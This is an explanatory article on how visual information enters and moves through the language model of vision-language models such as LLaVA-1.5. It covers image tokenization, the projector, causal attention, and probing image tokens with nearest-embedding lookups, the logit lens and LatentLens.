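# How visual information flows into the language model of vision-language models

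## How an image becomes tokens that a language model reads

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. Most open VLMs join an image encoder, which turns a picture into a set of vectors, to a large language model, which writes text one piece at a time. A small trained network called the projector converts the encoder's vectors into the format of the language model's input. The language model then processes the picture and words as one sequence, an approach called the concatenation design. Some other VLMs keep the image vectors outside the text sequence and feed them to the language model through separate attention layers.

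The best-known example is LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) and built from an existing image encoder and an existing chat model, Vicuna. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) introduced an improved version, LLaVA-1.5, later that year. Its weights and training data are public and its architecture is about as simple as a VLM can be, so researchers often use it to study how these models work internally. The design is easiest to understand by following one input through it. Here the input is a photograph of a man in a yellow shirt and a question from the LLaVA-1.5 paper, "What is the color of the shirt that the man is wearing?"

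### From pixels to 576 image tokens

LLaVA-1.5 first makes the photograph square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. Its image encoder is a Vision Transformer (ViT), an architecture from Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. A ViT cuts the picture into square patches and handles them the way a language model handles words. For an image of height $H$ and width $W$ and patches of side $P$, the number of patches is

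$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2} = \frac{336 \times 336}{14 \times 14} = 24 \times 24 = 576.$$

Each patch holds 14 × 14 pixels in three colours, or 588 numbers. A trained linear map turns these into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the encoder adds a position embedding, a trained vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers that mix them. This mixing runs in both directions, so any patch can draw on any other (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*). The output vector for a patch of the shirt may therefore carry information about the man's hat or the street behind him, and the vector for a patch of empty sky may carry information about the man.

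The encoder comes from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP was trained to match each image to its text within a batch of 32,768 pairs. For this comparison, a ViT represents the whole image as one vector, which it produces at an extra "class" position alongside the patches. LLaVA instead uses the grid of 576 patch vectors. CLIP's training gave these vectors no target of their own and shaped them only through their role in producing the whole-image vector, which is one reason their contents are hard to predict.

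The vectors then pass through the projector, which was a single matrix in the original LLaVA and is two linear layers with a nonlinear function between them in LLaVA-1.5. It maps each vector from a width of 1,024 to 4,096, the input width of the language model in the 7-billion-parameter version. It processes each vector separately, so 576 vectors go in and 576 image tokens come out, still in grid order.

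Converting the question into vectors takes fewer steps. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up each one in a table that holds one trained vector, called an embedding, for each vocabulary entry. An image token has the same number of dimensions as an embedding and also occupies a position in the sequence, but it corresponds to no entry in the table and need not be close to any word's embedding.

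The full input consists of, in order, a system message (a standing instruction to the assistant), the 576 image tokens, the question tokens, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the last position, at the end of that marker. With a question as short as the one about the shirt, image tokens fill roughly 90% of the positions.

### What happens in a layer

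The language model accounts for more than 95% of LLaVA-1.5's parameters at the 7B size, by the count of Neo and colleagues. It consists of 32 layers of identical form, each with its own weights. After every layer there is one vector at every position, called the hidden state. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is a sum:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}.$$

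Here $h_i^{\ell-1}$ is the previous layer's hidden state, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of attention, and $f_i^{\ell}$ is the output of a feed-forward network. At layer 0 the hidden state is the input vector, which is either an image token or a word embedding. Because each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, information from the input can survive many layers unless a later addition cancels it.

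Attention is the step in which one position takes in content from others. The standard form comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*; with the mask written out, it is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V.$$

Three trained matrices turn each hidden state into a query, a key and a value, which are the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$. The dot product of position $i$'s query with position $j$'s key gives a score for how strongly $i$ should draw on $j$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, stops the scores from growing with $d_k$. Softmax converts each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output at position $i$ is the average of the values, weighted by row $i$. A layer runs many of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices,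 and combines their outputs into $a_i^{\ell}$.

The causal mask $M$ equals 0 where position $j$ is at or before position $i$, and minus infinity where $j$ comes later. Softmax turns minus infinity into a weight of exactly zero. If the second of three positions has a score of 2 for the first, 1 for itself and a masked score for the third, the weights are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the mask prevents a position from attending to the token it is supposed to predict during training.

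The feed-forward network applies the same function to each position separately, so it can transform the information already at a position but cannot bring in information from other positions.

After the final layer $L$, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position $N$ by the output vocabulary matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each vocabulary entry:

$$P = \text{softmax}(W_U\, h_N^{L}).$$

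The result is a probability for every possible next token. If all has gone well, "Yellow" or its first fragment has the highest probability. The model appends the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the procedure for the next one.

### Who can read whom

Two facts about this computation underlie nearly every experiment on the flow of visual information. The first is that attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) bases its whole method on this fact. The last position starts out as text formatting and contains no information about the shirt. If the model answers correctly because of the picture, attention must have carried the colour there, either directly from the image tokens or through a position in between. A researcher can test a suspected path by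 setting the relevant entries of $M$ to minus infinity and checking whether the answer changes.

When the image comes before the question, the causal mask lets question tokens attend to image tokens but not the reverse. If a user asks about the man's shirt in a photograph, then starts a new conversation with the same photograph and asks about the weather, the hidden states at all 576 image positions are the same in both runs, at every layer. The language model therefore cannot adapt the image tokens to the question. It has to select the relevant information at the question tokens, at the last position of the input, or at the answer tokens as it generates them.

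In the language model, each image token can attend only to the system message and the patches earlier in the grid. The first patch, in the top left corner, cannot attend to any other patch, while the last, in the bottom right, can attend to all 575 others. This asymmetry is a little odd for a picture, which has no natural reason to start at the top left. It has limited practical effect because the encoder, which has no mask, has already mixed information between patches in both directions.

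Attention in layer $\ell$ uses the hidden states of layer $\ell - 1$, so whatever the final layer adds at an image position reaches no other position, and the model never uses it.

The concatenation design does not require this asymmetry. When Liu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA, they randomly placed the image before or after the first question, and in the examples where the question came first, the image tokens could attend to it. Most analyses, including those by Zhang and colleagues, cover the image-first order.

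### Two training choices that matter later

LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 were both trained in two stages. The first stage freezes the encoder and the language model and trains only the projector, on image-caption pairs (595,000 for LLaVA, 558,000 for LLaVA-1.5). Liu and colleagues compare this to training a visual tokenizer to suit a fixed language model. The second stage continues training the projector and also updates the language model, using instructions and answers about images (158,000 samples for the LLaVA chatbot, and a mixture of 665,000 for LLaVA-1.5 that includes some text-only conversations). The recipe is still used as a baseline. *ViCA* (2026), for example, keeps the LLaVA-1.5 data and settings so that it can fairly compare a different attention pattern.

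Whether the language model stays frozen during training affects what an experiment can show. A frozen model's layers have been trained only on text, so they must process image tokens with mechanisms they learned for text. Fine-tuning may adapt the layers to images, so a result from a fine-tuned model could reflect either those mechanisms or the adaptation. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language model frozen in its main experiments, which combine three language models with three image encoders and train only the nine projectors. Most other studies use released fine-tuned models, such as LLaVA-1.5.

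The other choice concerns the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a text-only model, every position in the training text carries a target, namely the token that comes next. LLaVA's training objective is instead the probability of the answer $X_a$ given the image $X_v$ and the instruction $X_{\text{instruct}}$:

$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct}}) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct},<i}, X_{a,<i}).$$

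The training objective is a product of probabilities over the answer tokens only, so it doesn't depend on what the output vocabulary matrix would predict at an image position. Training still influences image tokens, because the answer tokens attend to them and the error signal flows back along the same path. But it rewards image tokens for being useful to later positions, not for resembling words. If applying the vocabulary matrix to an image token halfway through the model yields the word "shirt", that is a discovery, because the training objective doesn't require it.

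### The models that recur, and their sizes

The model families InternVL, Qwen-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and its successor LLaVA-NeXT appear often in this literature. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) identifies LLaVA-NeXT as LLaVA version 1.6 and credits it with a better data mixture for reasoning and for reading text in images. The more important differences here are how many pixels the models take in and how many image tokens they make from them.

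| Model | Image input | Image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | one image of 336 × 336 pixels | 576 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | up to four tiles of 336 × 336, plus a reduced copy of the whole image | up to 2,880 |
| Qwen-VL | one image of 448 × 448 | 256 |
| Qwen2-VL | close to the image's own resolution | about one per 28 × 28 pixels |
| InternVL2 | one or more tiles of 448 × 448 | 256 per tile |

A higher-resolution image does not always produce more tokens. At 448 by 448 pixels, an encoder with 14-pixel patches produces 1,024 vectors, which both Qwen-VL and InternVL2 condense to 256 before the language model. Each image token represents a 28-pixel square in InternVL2 but a 14-pixel square in LLaVA-1.5, so a claim such as "half the image tokens are unnecessary" means something different for each model.

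In the LLaVA-1.5 paper, Liu and colleagues raised the input resolution from 224 to 336 pixels, which increased the number of patches, and so of tokens, from 256 to 576. Accuracy on GQA, a test of questions about everyday photographs, rose from 50.3 to 51.4, while the score on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended conversation about images, fell from 30.8 to 30.3. They also built a high-resolution variant that divides the image into tiles and adds a smaller copy of the whole image. At 448 pixels, the 13B version scored 3.3 points higher on MM-Vet than the standard 13B model, with the clearest improvements on tasks that need fine detail, such as reading text. These scores do not show which tokens the model used, but a gain of about one point on GQA from more than twice as many tokens suggests that many questions need only a fraction of them.

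Most findings come from open models with about 4 to 13 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues use four LLaVA models with 7, 8 or 13 billion. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) covers models from 4 to 13 billion and one of 90 billion, and Krojer and colleagues go up to 72 billion. Researchers use these models because blocking attention or replacing hidden states requires access to the weights and enough memory to run the model many times. They can't access the weights of most commercial models, so there is little direct evidence on whether the largest of those work the same way.

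The architecture limits what can happen to visual information but does not determine what a trained model does with it. The image tokens match no vocabulary entries, so it is unclear what they contain, or whether the shirt's colour is in the tokens where the shirt is or spread across the grid. The mask allows that content to reach the answer directly or through the question tokens, but the equations do not show which path a trained model relies on, or how many of the 576 vectors it needs to answer "Yellow".

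## What the projector produces and how far it resembles word embeddings

The projector converts image vectors into a form the language model can use. Researchers have compared the resulting image tokens with the language model's embedding table and found that some lie near the embeddings of fitting words, but many do not. For a patch of the man's yellow shirt, a fitting word would be "shirt" or "yellow". The share of tokens that lie near fitting words varies a great deal between models.

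### What the projector computes

The simplest projector, as in the original LLaVA, turns each encoder output $v_i$ into an image token $p_i$ with a linear map:

$$p_i = W v_i + b.$$

The two-layer version in LLaVA-1.5, a small multilayer perceptron (MLP) with nonlinear function $\sigma$, is

$$p_i = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 v_i + b_1) + b_2.$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, the projector's input vectors have 1,024 dimensions and its output vectors have 4,096. At these sizes, the linear map would have about 4 million weights. The MLP has about 21 million, roughly 0.3% of the language model's 7 billion.

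A linear map from 1,024 to 4,096 numbers can reach only a 1,024-dimensional slice of the space that the word embeddings occupy. Most embeddings will not lie exactly in that slice, so a linear projector could not reproduce the whole vocabulary even if trained to do so. Its outputs can still point roughly towards many words, and training can tilt the slice towards the useful ones. The MLP bends the slice, which gives it more freedom, but it is unclear how much this freedom matters. *MAGMA* (2021), which describes an early model of this type, reports no improvement from replacing the linear map with an MLP or a small transformer, although Liu and colleagues did get better results from an MLP in LLaVA-1.5.

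*Semantic Consistency of Vision Tokens* (2026) lists two other common connectors alongside the MLP, the Q-Former and the Perceiver Resampler. Both are resamplers. A resampler holds a fixed set of $K$ trained query vectors, and each query collects content from all the encoder's outputs by attention. In simplified form,

$$p_k = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_{ki}\, U v_i, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K,$$

where $U$ is a trained matrix and the weights $\alpha_{ki}$ sum to 1 for each query. The output has $K$ tokens however many patches go in. A resampler's token also has no fixed place in the picture, so nobody can check whether it matches "its" patch. Nearly all the evidence below comes from projectors that handle each patch separately, and Krojer and colleagues warn that resamplers may behave differently.

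With either design, the number of tokens does not depend on what the picture shows, so a photo of a blank wall gets as many as a photo of a crowded street of the same size. *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (2026) treats this as a difference between image tokens and words, and proposes grouping similar patch features and turning each group into one token.

### What the loss rewards

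In the first training stage, when only the projector learns, the loss for a caption with words $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, p_1, \dots, p_N),$$

leaving out any instruction that precedes the caption. For a linear projector, the training signal is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p_i}\, v_i^{\top}.$$

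The factor $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial p_i$ measures how the caption's probability changes when image token $i$ moves slightly. Neither expression contains a distance between an image token and a word's embedding, so training moves the shirt's token away from the embedding of "shirt" if that makes the correct caption more probable.

There is still reason to expect some resemblance, because the frozen language model has only received word embeddings as input. A vector near a word's embedding is therefore a safe way to convey that word's meaning, though other vectors may also work, or work better.

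Krojer and colleagues retrained one of their projectors from a different random seed and found the nearest text for each image token with LatentLens, their method for comparing image tokens with words in full sentences. On average, only 2.5 of the five nearest text tokens matched those of the original projector, though about the same share of image tokens had readable neighbours. Training on captions therefore tends to place image tokens near related text without determining their exact positions. This tendency depends on the task, because when they trained a projector only to answer "top" or "bottom" to questions about where an object was, the share of image tokens with readable neighbours fell from 72% to 38%.

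A closer match between the projector's outputs and word embeddings requires an extra term in the loss. *Bridging Vision and Language Spaces with Assignment Prediction* (2024) adds such a term, which LLaVA lacks. The term pushes image and text representations to contain the same information, and a weight sets how much it counts relative to the usual caption loss.

### The early view: soft prompts without words

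The frozen set-up began as a test of how similar vision models and language models are. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (*Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, 2022) joined an image encoder to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model that had seen only text. They froze both models and trained only a linear map between them, using image captions. They reasoned that if a linear map was enough, the two models must already organise concepts in similar ways.

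Training only the projector was enough for decent captions. With a CLIP encoder, the model scored 54.9 on COCO photographs by CIDEr-D, which rewards informative words that also appear in human captions. The paper's own version of MAGMA, which also trains the encoder and some layers added to the language model, scored 47.5. With a randomly weighted encoder, the model scored about 5.

The result depended on the encoder. Merullo and colleagues also tried BEIT, an encoder trained only on images, by predicting hidden parts of them. Its captions scored 22.3 on COCO. On photographs of animals, the captions named the right animal 59% of the time with CLIP and 13% with BEIT. BEIT's mistakes were usually close, such as a similar animal, so the linear map was carrying over general appearance but not the distinctions needed to choose the right word. On questions about images, with four worked examples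 in the prompt, the BEIT version did worse than GPT-J with no image (31.7% against 37.0%).

Merullo and colleagues described the projector's outputs as soft prompts, which are trained vectors that go into a language model's input but don't correspond to any entry in its vocabulary. They used the term to describe their method and did not look up which words the vectors were near.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) used the BEIT version to test whether the projector's outputs correspond to words that describe the image. For 1,000 COCO images, they replaced each image token with its five nearest vocabulary entries and scored those words with CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to rate how well a text matches an image. The words scored 19.17, about the same as words found in the same way from random vectors (19.22) and lower than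 the model's captions (23.62). They concluded that the projector does not translate images into words and that the translation happens inside the language model.

By 2024 this had become a general view. Neo and colleagues wrote that the projector's outputs have no semantic meaning when decoded through the vocabulary, citing Merullo and colleagues among others. The direct evidence from Schwettmann and colleagues was much narrower. It came from one model, whose encoder was trained without language and led to the weakest captions of the three pretrained encoders.

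### Looking up the nearest word

The lookup itself is simple. For an image token $p$ and the embedding $e_w$ of a vocabulary entry $w$, it computes the cosine similarity

$$\cos(p, e_w) = \frac{p \cdot e_w}{\lVert p \rVert\, \lVert e_w \rVert}$$

for every $w$ and returns the entries with the highest values, usually the top five. A cosine of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

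A toy example shows what this does and does not measure. Suppose that the encoder's vectors have two entries, the language model's have three, and the projector is linear with no offset. A patch of the yellow shirt has $v = (2, 1)$, and

$$p = Wv = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The vocabulary has three words, each with an embedding of length 0.3:

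| Word | Embedding | Dot product with $p$ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| shirt | (0.2, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| yellow | (0.1, 0.2, −0.2) | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| street | (−0.2, 0.2, 0.1) | −0.2 | −0.18 |

The lookup returns "shirt", then "yellow". The image token $p$ is about 12 times as long as either embedding and points between the two, which is how one vector could in principle represent both an object and its colour. The lookup ignores length, since making $p$ a hundred times longer would leave every cosine unchanged. It also always returns a word. If the vocabulary contained only "street", it would return "street" despite the negative cosine.

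When cosines are low, the nearest vocabulary entry may be a chance match. Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, trained a LLaVA model with Qwen2.5-3B as its language model. They found that the vocabulary entries nearest to image tokens were mostly unrelated strings, such as "_DM", "_status" and tab characters. For most patches, the highest cosine was about 0.1. Qwen2.5-3B has roughly 150,000 vocabulary entries with 2,048-dimensional embeddings. If those embeddings pointed in random directions, the best match for an arbitrary vector would also have a cosine of about 0.1. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, but by this estimate the nearest entry is hardly better than chance. Kim and colleagues show selected patches and do not count how many had a fitting word.

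### Object labels at the input

In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) named the lookup EmbedLens and tested it quantitatively on COCO images, which come with object labels. For each label, they checked whether it appeared among the five nearest vocabulary entries of any image token. They ran the test on LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL, and compared EmbedLens with the logit lens, which applies the model's output vocabulary matrix to a hidden state to see which words score highest. EmbedLens recovered more of the correct labels from the input through the middle layers.

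This is evidence against the older view. The language model has not yet processed an image token at the input, so if "bus" is among the token's nearest entries there, the match comes from the encoder and the projector. The comparison with the logit lens is a weak test, though, because the output matrix is used to predict the next word after the last layer, and there is little reason for it to suit a vector that has not been through any layers.

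The measure is also lenient, because an image can pass with a single matching token. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, so each label has up to 2,880 chances to appear. Only about 2% of the tokens inside an object's outline carried its label at the input. The test shows that readable object names are present somewhere among the image tokens, but it doesn't show that image tokens in general resemble words.

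Fan and colleagues also looked at how tokens from 10,000 COCO images group together. In LLaVA-1.5, one large cluster, around 30% of the tokens, lay far from the text embeddings and hardly changed between images. The text embeddings nearest to it were those of punctuation and word fragments. Several smaller clusters lay close to the centre of the text embeddings, and their tokens often had several fitting words among their neighbours. Fan and colleagues call about 60% of the tokens "alive", meaning they carry image-specific content, and divide the rest into attention sinks and "dead" tokens that contribute almost nothing.

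This division may be specific to LLaVA-1.5 and its CLIP encoder. The 13B version showed nearly the same clusters as the 7B version, but Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL did not have the repetitive clusters. Their tokens are more varied, but not necessarily more word-like.

### The one-patch test

Fan and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that a single image token "routinely bundles" several attributes, such as an object's identity, colour and shape. To test this, they made images in which one object or a short piece of text fits in a single patch, then asked the model what it was, what colour it was and how many there were. The benchmark has 70 images: 30 of objects, 20 of text on a white border, and 20 of text on a coloured background.

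The model recognised only six of the objects, and for five of those it also got the colour and the count right. Fan and colleagues point out that the model could not have guessed the colours from the objects, so it must have had some information about the colours.

Six cases are too few to support "routinely", because five successes out of six are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 44% and 97%. The rate also applies only to objects the model had already recognised. The model answered all three questions correctly for five of the 30 object images.

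I would expect low recognition for objects this small anyway, so the failures are not strong evidence against the claim either. The larger problem is that the design does not isolate the token. The encoder mixes information between patches, so information about an object that fits in one patch may still be spread across many tokens, and the language model can attend to all of them when it answers.

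In one image, the digit "9" had a green surround, and the model said the digit was green. It still said green after Fan and colleagues recoloured the digit blue, but when they changed the surround instead, the answer changed with it. The model was taking the colour from the area around the digit, and quite possibly from other tokens. A sharper test would remove or replace every token except the one under study.

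The model could read images of strings such as "Fu", "Ty" and even "Jack", but often failed on "tT" and "gb", which the tokenizer splits into two pieces. This may be because an image token can convey one vocabulary entry more easily than two. But the readable strings are also more common in ordinary text, and the test does not separate the two explanations.

### How the answer varies between models

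Krojer and colleagues provide the best comparison of model families. They trained nine projectors under the same conditions and ran the same nearest-embedding lookup on each. For 100 sampled patches per model, they asked GPT-5 whether at least one of the five nearest entries related to the patch or to the rest of the image. With OLMo as the language model, 34–62% of image tokens passed this test, from the input layer onward, compared with 20–50% for Llama 3 and less than 20% for Qwen2. The sampling margin is up to about 10 points either way, so small differences are unreliable, but the gap between OLMo and Qwen2 is too large to be explained by sampling error.

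These figures help explain the earlier disagreement. Kim and colleagues found almost no fitting words in a model built on a later Qwen version, which is consistent with the low figures for Qwen2. Fan and colleagues found correct labels in Qwen2.5-VL too, but they required only one matching token per image, which a model can produce even when very few of its tokens are readable.

The cause of the negative result from Schwettmann and colleagues is unknown. BEIT's lack of language training does not seem enough to explain it, because DINOv2, one of the encoders that Krojer and colleagues used, also learned from images alone and still produced readable tokens when paired with OLMo. The older, BEIT-based model also had a different language model, a different projector and much shorter training captions. Nobody has varied these one at a time with the nearest-embedding lookup.

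Results for six released models were similarly mixed. Averaged over all layers, the lookup usually found fitting words for between 11% and 35% of image tokens, but for Molmo-72B it did so for 70%.

In most models, a minority of image tokens have a related word among their five nearest static word embeddings, and in a few models around half or more do. This resemblance is loose and applies only to the direction of the embeddings, not their length.

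An image token can carry meaning even if it matches the embedding table poorly. The table has one vector for each entry, so "shirt" has the same embedding in "a yellow shirt" and "lost his shirt", whereas an image token has already been through an encoder that mixes in information from its surroundings. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) compares image tokens with one another instead of with words, and finds that at the input a token's nearest neighbours already come from visually related regions. It also finds that the embedding table is a rather poor guide to meaning, with ordinary words lying close to the names of scraped websites. LatentLens compares image tokens with text that has passed through some of the language model's layers, which may be a fairer comparison.

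## Reading image tokens at each layer with the logit lens and its successors

The embedding table represents words as they enter the language model, so it is poorly suited to interpreting a hidden state twenty layers later. Most studies of the later layers have instead used the logit lens, which applies the output vocabulary matrix $W_U$ to the hidden state to give each vocabulary entry a score, or logit. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 for text-only models.

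### What the logit lens computes

Each layer adds to the hidden state, so the final state at position $i$ equals the state after layer $\ell$ plus everything that later layers add. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the final scores split in the same way:

$$W_U h_i^{L} = W_U h_i^{\ell} + W_U \sum_{m=\ell+1}^{L} \left(a_i^{m} + f_i^{m}\right).$$

The logit lens keeps the first term, drops the second and applies softmax. The result is what the model would predict at position $i$ if the remaining layers added nothing.

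The logit lens scores words using only what the layers have contributed so far, so later layers can change which word ranks highest. Suppose that at a patch of the yellow shirt, "shirt" scores 3 and "street" scores 1 after layer 20. With only these two words in the vocabulary, the lens gives "shirt" a probability of 0.88. If the remaining layers lower the score for "shirt" by 1 and raise the score for "street" by 4, the final scores are 2 and 5, and "street" ranks highest.

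The logit lens can be expected to give sensible readings on text because next-token training leads the layers to move each hidden state gradually towards the output vector of the predicted word. LLaVA's image tokens have no such target, so Neo and colleagues were surprised that the lens works on them.

### Object names in the later layers

Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5 on 170 COCO photographs, each with an object about half as wide and a third as high as the picture. For each patch of the object, they checked whether the highest-scoring vocabulary entry was the object's class name. In each image's best layer, the top entry was correct for an average of 23.7% of these patches. The best layer was on average number 25.7 of 33, apparently counting the input as a layer.

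Choosing the best layer separately for each image raises this figure. But the test is also strict, because a chance match with the top entry is very unlikely and a correct word other than the class name counts as a failure. In some images, the lens gave words that are not class names. On a patterned sweater, it gave "swe", "diam" and "cross", apparently for the garment and its pattern. On a child's face it gave "look" and "gaz", and in a photograph of a switch it gave Chinese and Korean words for "year" and "month".

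Qwen2-VL-2B scored only 6.5% on 253 images. Its best layer was 25.1 of 29, so both models peak late. Neo and colleagues describe the 6.5% as a share of "the visual tokens" rather than of the object's patches, so the two percentages may not be comparable.

In a photograph of apples, the logit lens decoded some background patches as numbers, possibly the count of apples. Neo and colleagues replaced those image tokens with an average vector before the language model, and the numbers still appeared at the same positions, so they must have come from the language model's own processing, perhaps through attention to other patches. The model's description of the picture didn't change either, but the numbers may still have contributed to it, because the replacement didn't remove them.

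The logit lens can work even when the language model has not been fine-tuned on images. When Krojer and colleagues kept the language model OLMo frozen, the lens gave at least one fitting word among its top five for 60–80% of image tokens at layers 24 and 30. The frozen layers also seem to keep predicting the next word when they process image tokens. At one patch in an image of printed words, the LatentLens method gave "couch", while the logit lens gave "potato", a likely next word. This helps explain why the lens works, since the layers apply the operations they learned for predicting words to image tokens. It also means that a reading can name a likely next word instead of what the patch shows.

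### Detecting and editing out hallucinated objects

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, used the lens to find hallucinated objects, which a model mentions although they are not in the picture. They defined the model's internal confidence in an object $o$ as the highest probability that the lens gives its name at any layer and any image token:

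$$c_o = \max_{\ell,\, i}\; \text{softmax}(W_U h_i^{\ell})_o.$$

For LLaVA-1.5, this measure is the maximum of 32 × 576 = 18,432 readings. Jiang and colleagues computed it for the 80 COCO object classes on 5,000 photographs, in both LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, an older VLM with a frozen language model. Objects in a photograph tended to score higher than absent ones. Using the measure to detect hallucinations improved mean average precision, a standard detection score, by 22% in one model and 47% in the other.

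They then edited the image tokens. For each object, they passed its name through the language model as text and took the hidden state $t$ of its last token. From every image token's hidden state $h$ that had a positive dot product with $t$, they subtracted a multiple of $t$:

$$h' = h - \alpha\, \frac{h \cdot t}{\lVert t \rVert^2}\, t.$$

This edit, applied to one object at a time, removed 86% of hallucinated objects from LLaVA's captions but only 7% of objects that were actually in the image. The figures for InstructBLIP were 83% and 16%. When Jiang and colleagues used their detection method instead of human labels to choose which objects to remove, hallucinations fell by up to 25.7%.

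They conclude that hallucinated objects have a weaker presence in the image tokens. The edit shows that changing image tokens along a word's direction can change the caption, which reading the tokens alone can't show. But the edit does more than erase the component along $t$, which would take $\alpha = 1$. The LLaVA experiments used $\alpha = 3.5$, which reverses the component and makes it two and a half times as large. Most real objects still stayed in the captions, so the model must have other information about them. One source may be the layers before layer 19, where the edit was made, since other positions could still attend to the unedited image states there.

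### LatentLens: comparing image tokens with words in context

Jiang and colleagues took their text vector from inside the language model, not from a vocabulary matrix. LatentLens makes the same move on a much larger scale. It works as follows:

1. Krojer and colleagues run 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs, through the language model as text.
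2. They save the hidden states of the words at eight layers, with at most 20 states per vocabulary entry at each layer.
3. They compare an image token's hidden state with all the saved states by cosine similarity and keep the five closest, whichever layers these come from.
4. GPT-5 judges the five matching words by the same rule as for the nearest-embedding lookup: at least one must fit. It sees the picture with a box around the patch and its eight neighbours.

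For a patch of a tower, a match might be the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". GPT-5 is given only the word to judge, partly because its judgements were inconsistent when it was given full sentences. The full sentence is still useful to a human reader. Krojer and colleagues checked 50 successful cases by hand and found that the preceding words improved the description in 64% and were misleading in 8%.

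Averaged over 15 models and all layers, LatentLens found 68% of image tokens interpretable, compared with 32% for the nearest-embedding lookup and 24% for the logit lens. Among the released models, Molmo-7B-D reached 86%, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B reached 55–62%, and LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B reached only 33–35%. The last two do not fit the paper's claim that most image tokens are interpretable in every model.

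One possible explanation for the logit lens's low score is that intermediate states are in a different format from final ones. The tuned lens tries to correct for this by adding a trained linear adjustment at each layer before applying $W_U$. Krojer and colleagues trained such adjustments on about 1.15 million image tokens per layer, for four pairs of language model and image encoder:

| Model pair | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
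|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 + SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 + DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2 + SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
| OLMo + CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |

The tuned lens mostly made readings of image tokens worse. This is less surprising given that it is trained to match the model's final-layer prediction at the same position. At image positions, the model was not trained to make that prediction describe the image.

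Results also depend on how the scores are read. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) keeps the output matrix but uses ranks instead of probabilities. To test for a yellow car, its method, VELens, checks whether "yellow" ranks above competing colours at the car's patches, and a small trained classifier combines the results from all layers. "Yellow" can be far from the top of the whole vocabulary and still rank consistently above "red" and "blue". The paper reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a true case scores higher than a false one, with 0.5 for guessing. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, ranks scored 0.97 for colours and probabilities scored 0.79. For telling an object's region from the rest of the picture, the scores were 0.90 and 0.53.

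### When image tokens come to resemble text

LatentLens can match an image token at one layer with text from another layer. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens at the input were closest to text states from the middle of the language model, often layer 8 or 16, rather than the first layers. They call this the Mid-Layer Leap. With OLMo and SigLIP, for instance, most closest matches at the input came from layer 8. From about layer 8 onward, image tokens matched text from their own layer. All six released models showed a similar leap, although in Qwen2-VL-7B it was only to layer 4.

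A likely reason is that a word needs several layers to absorb its context, while the encoder has already mixed information from an image token's surroundings into it.

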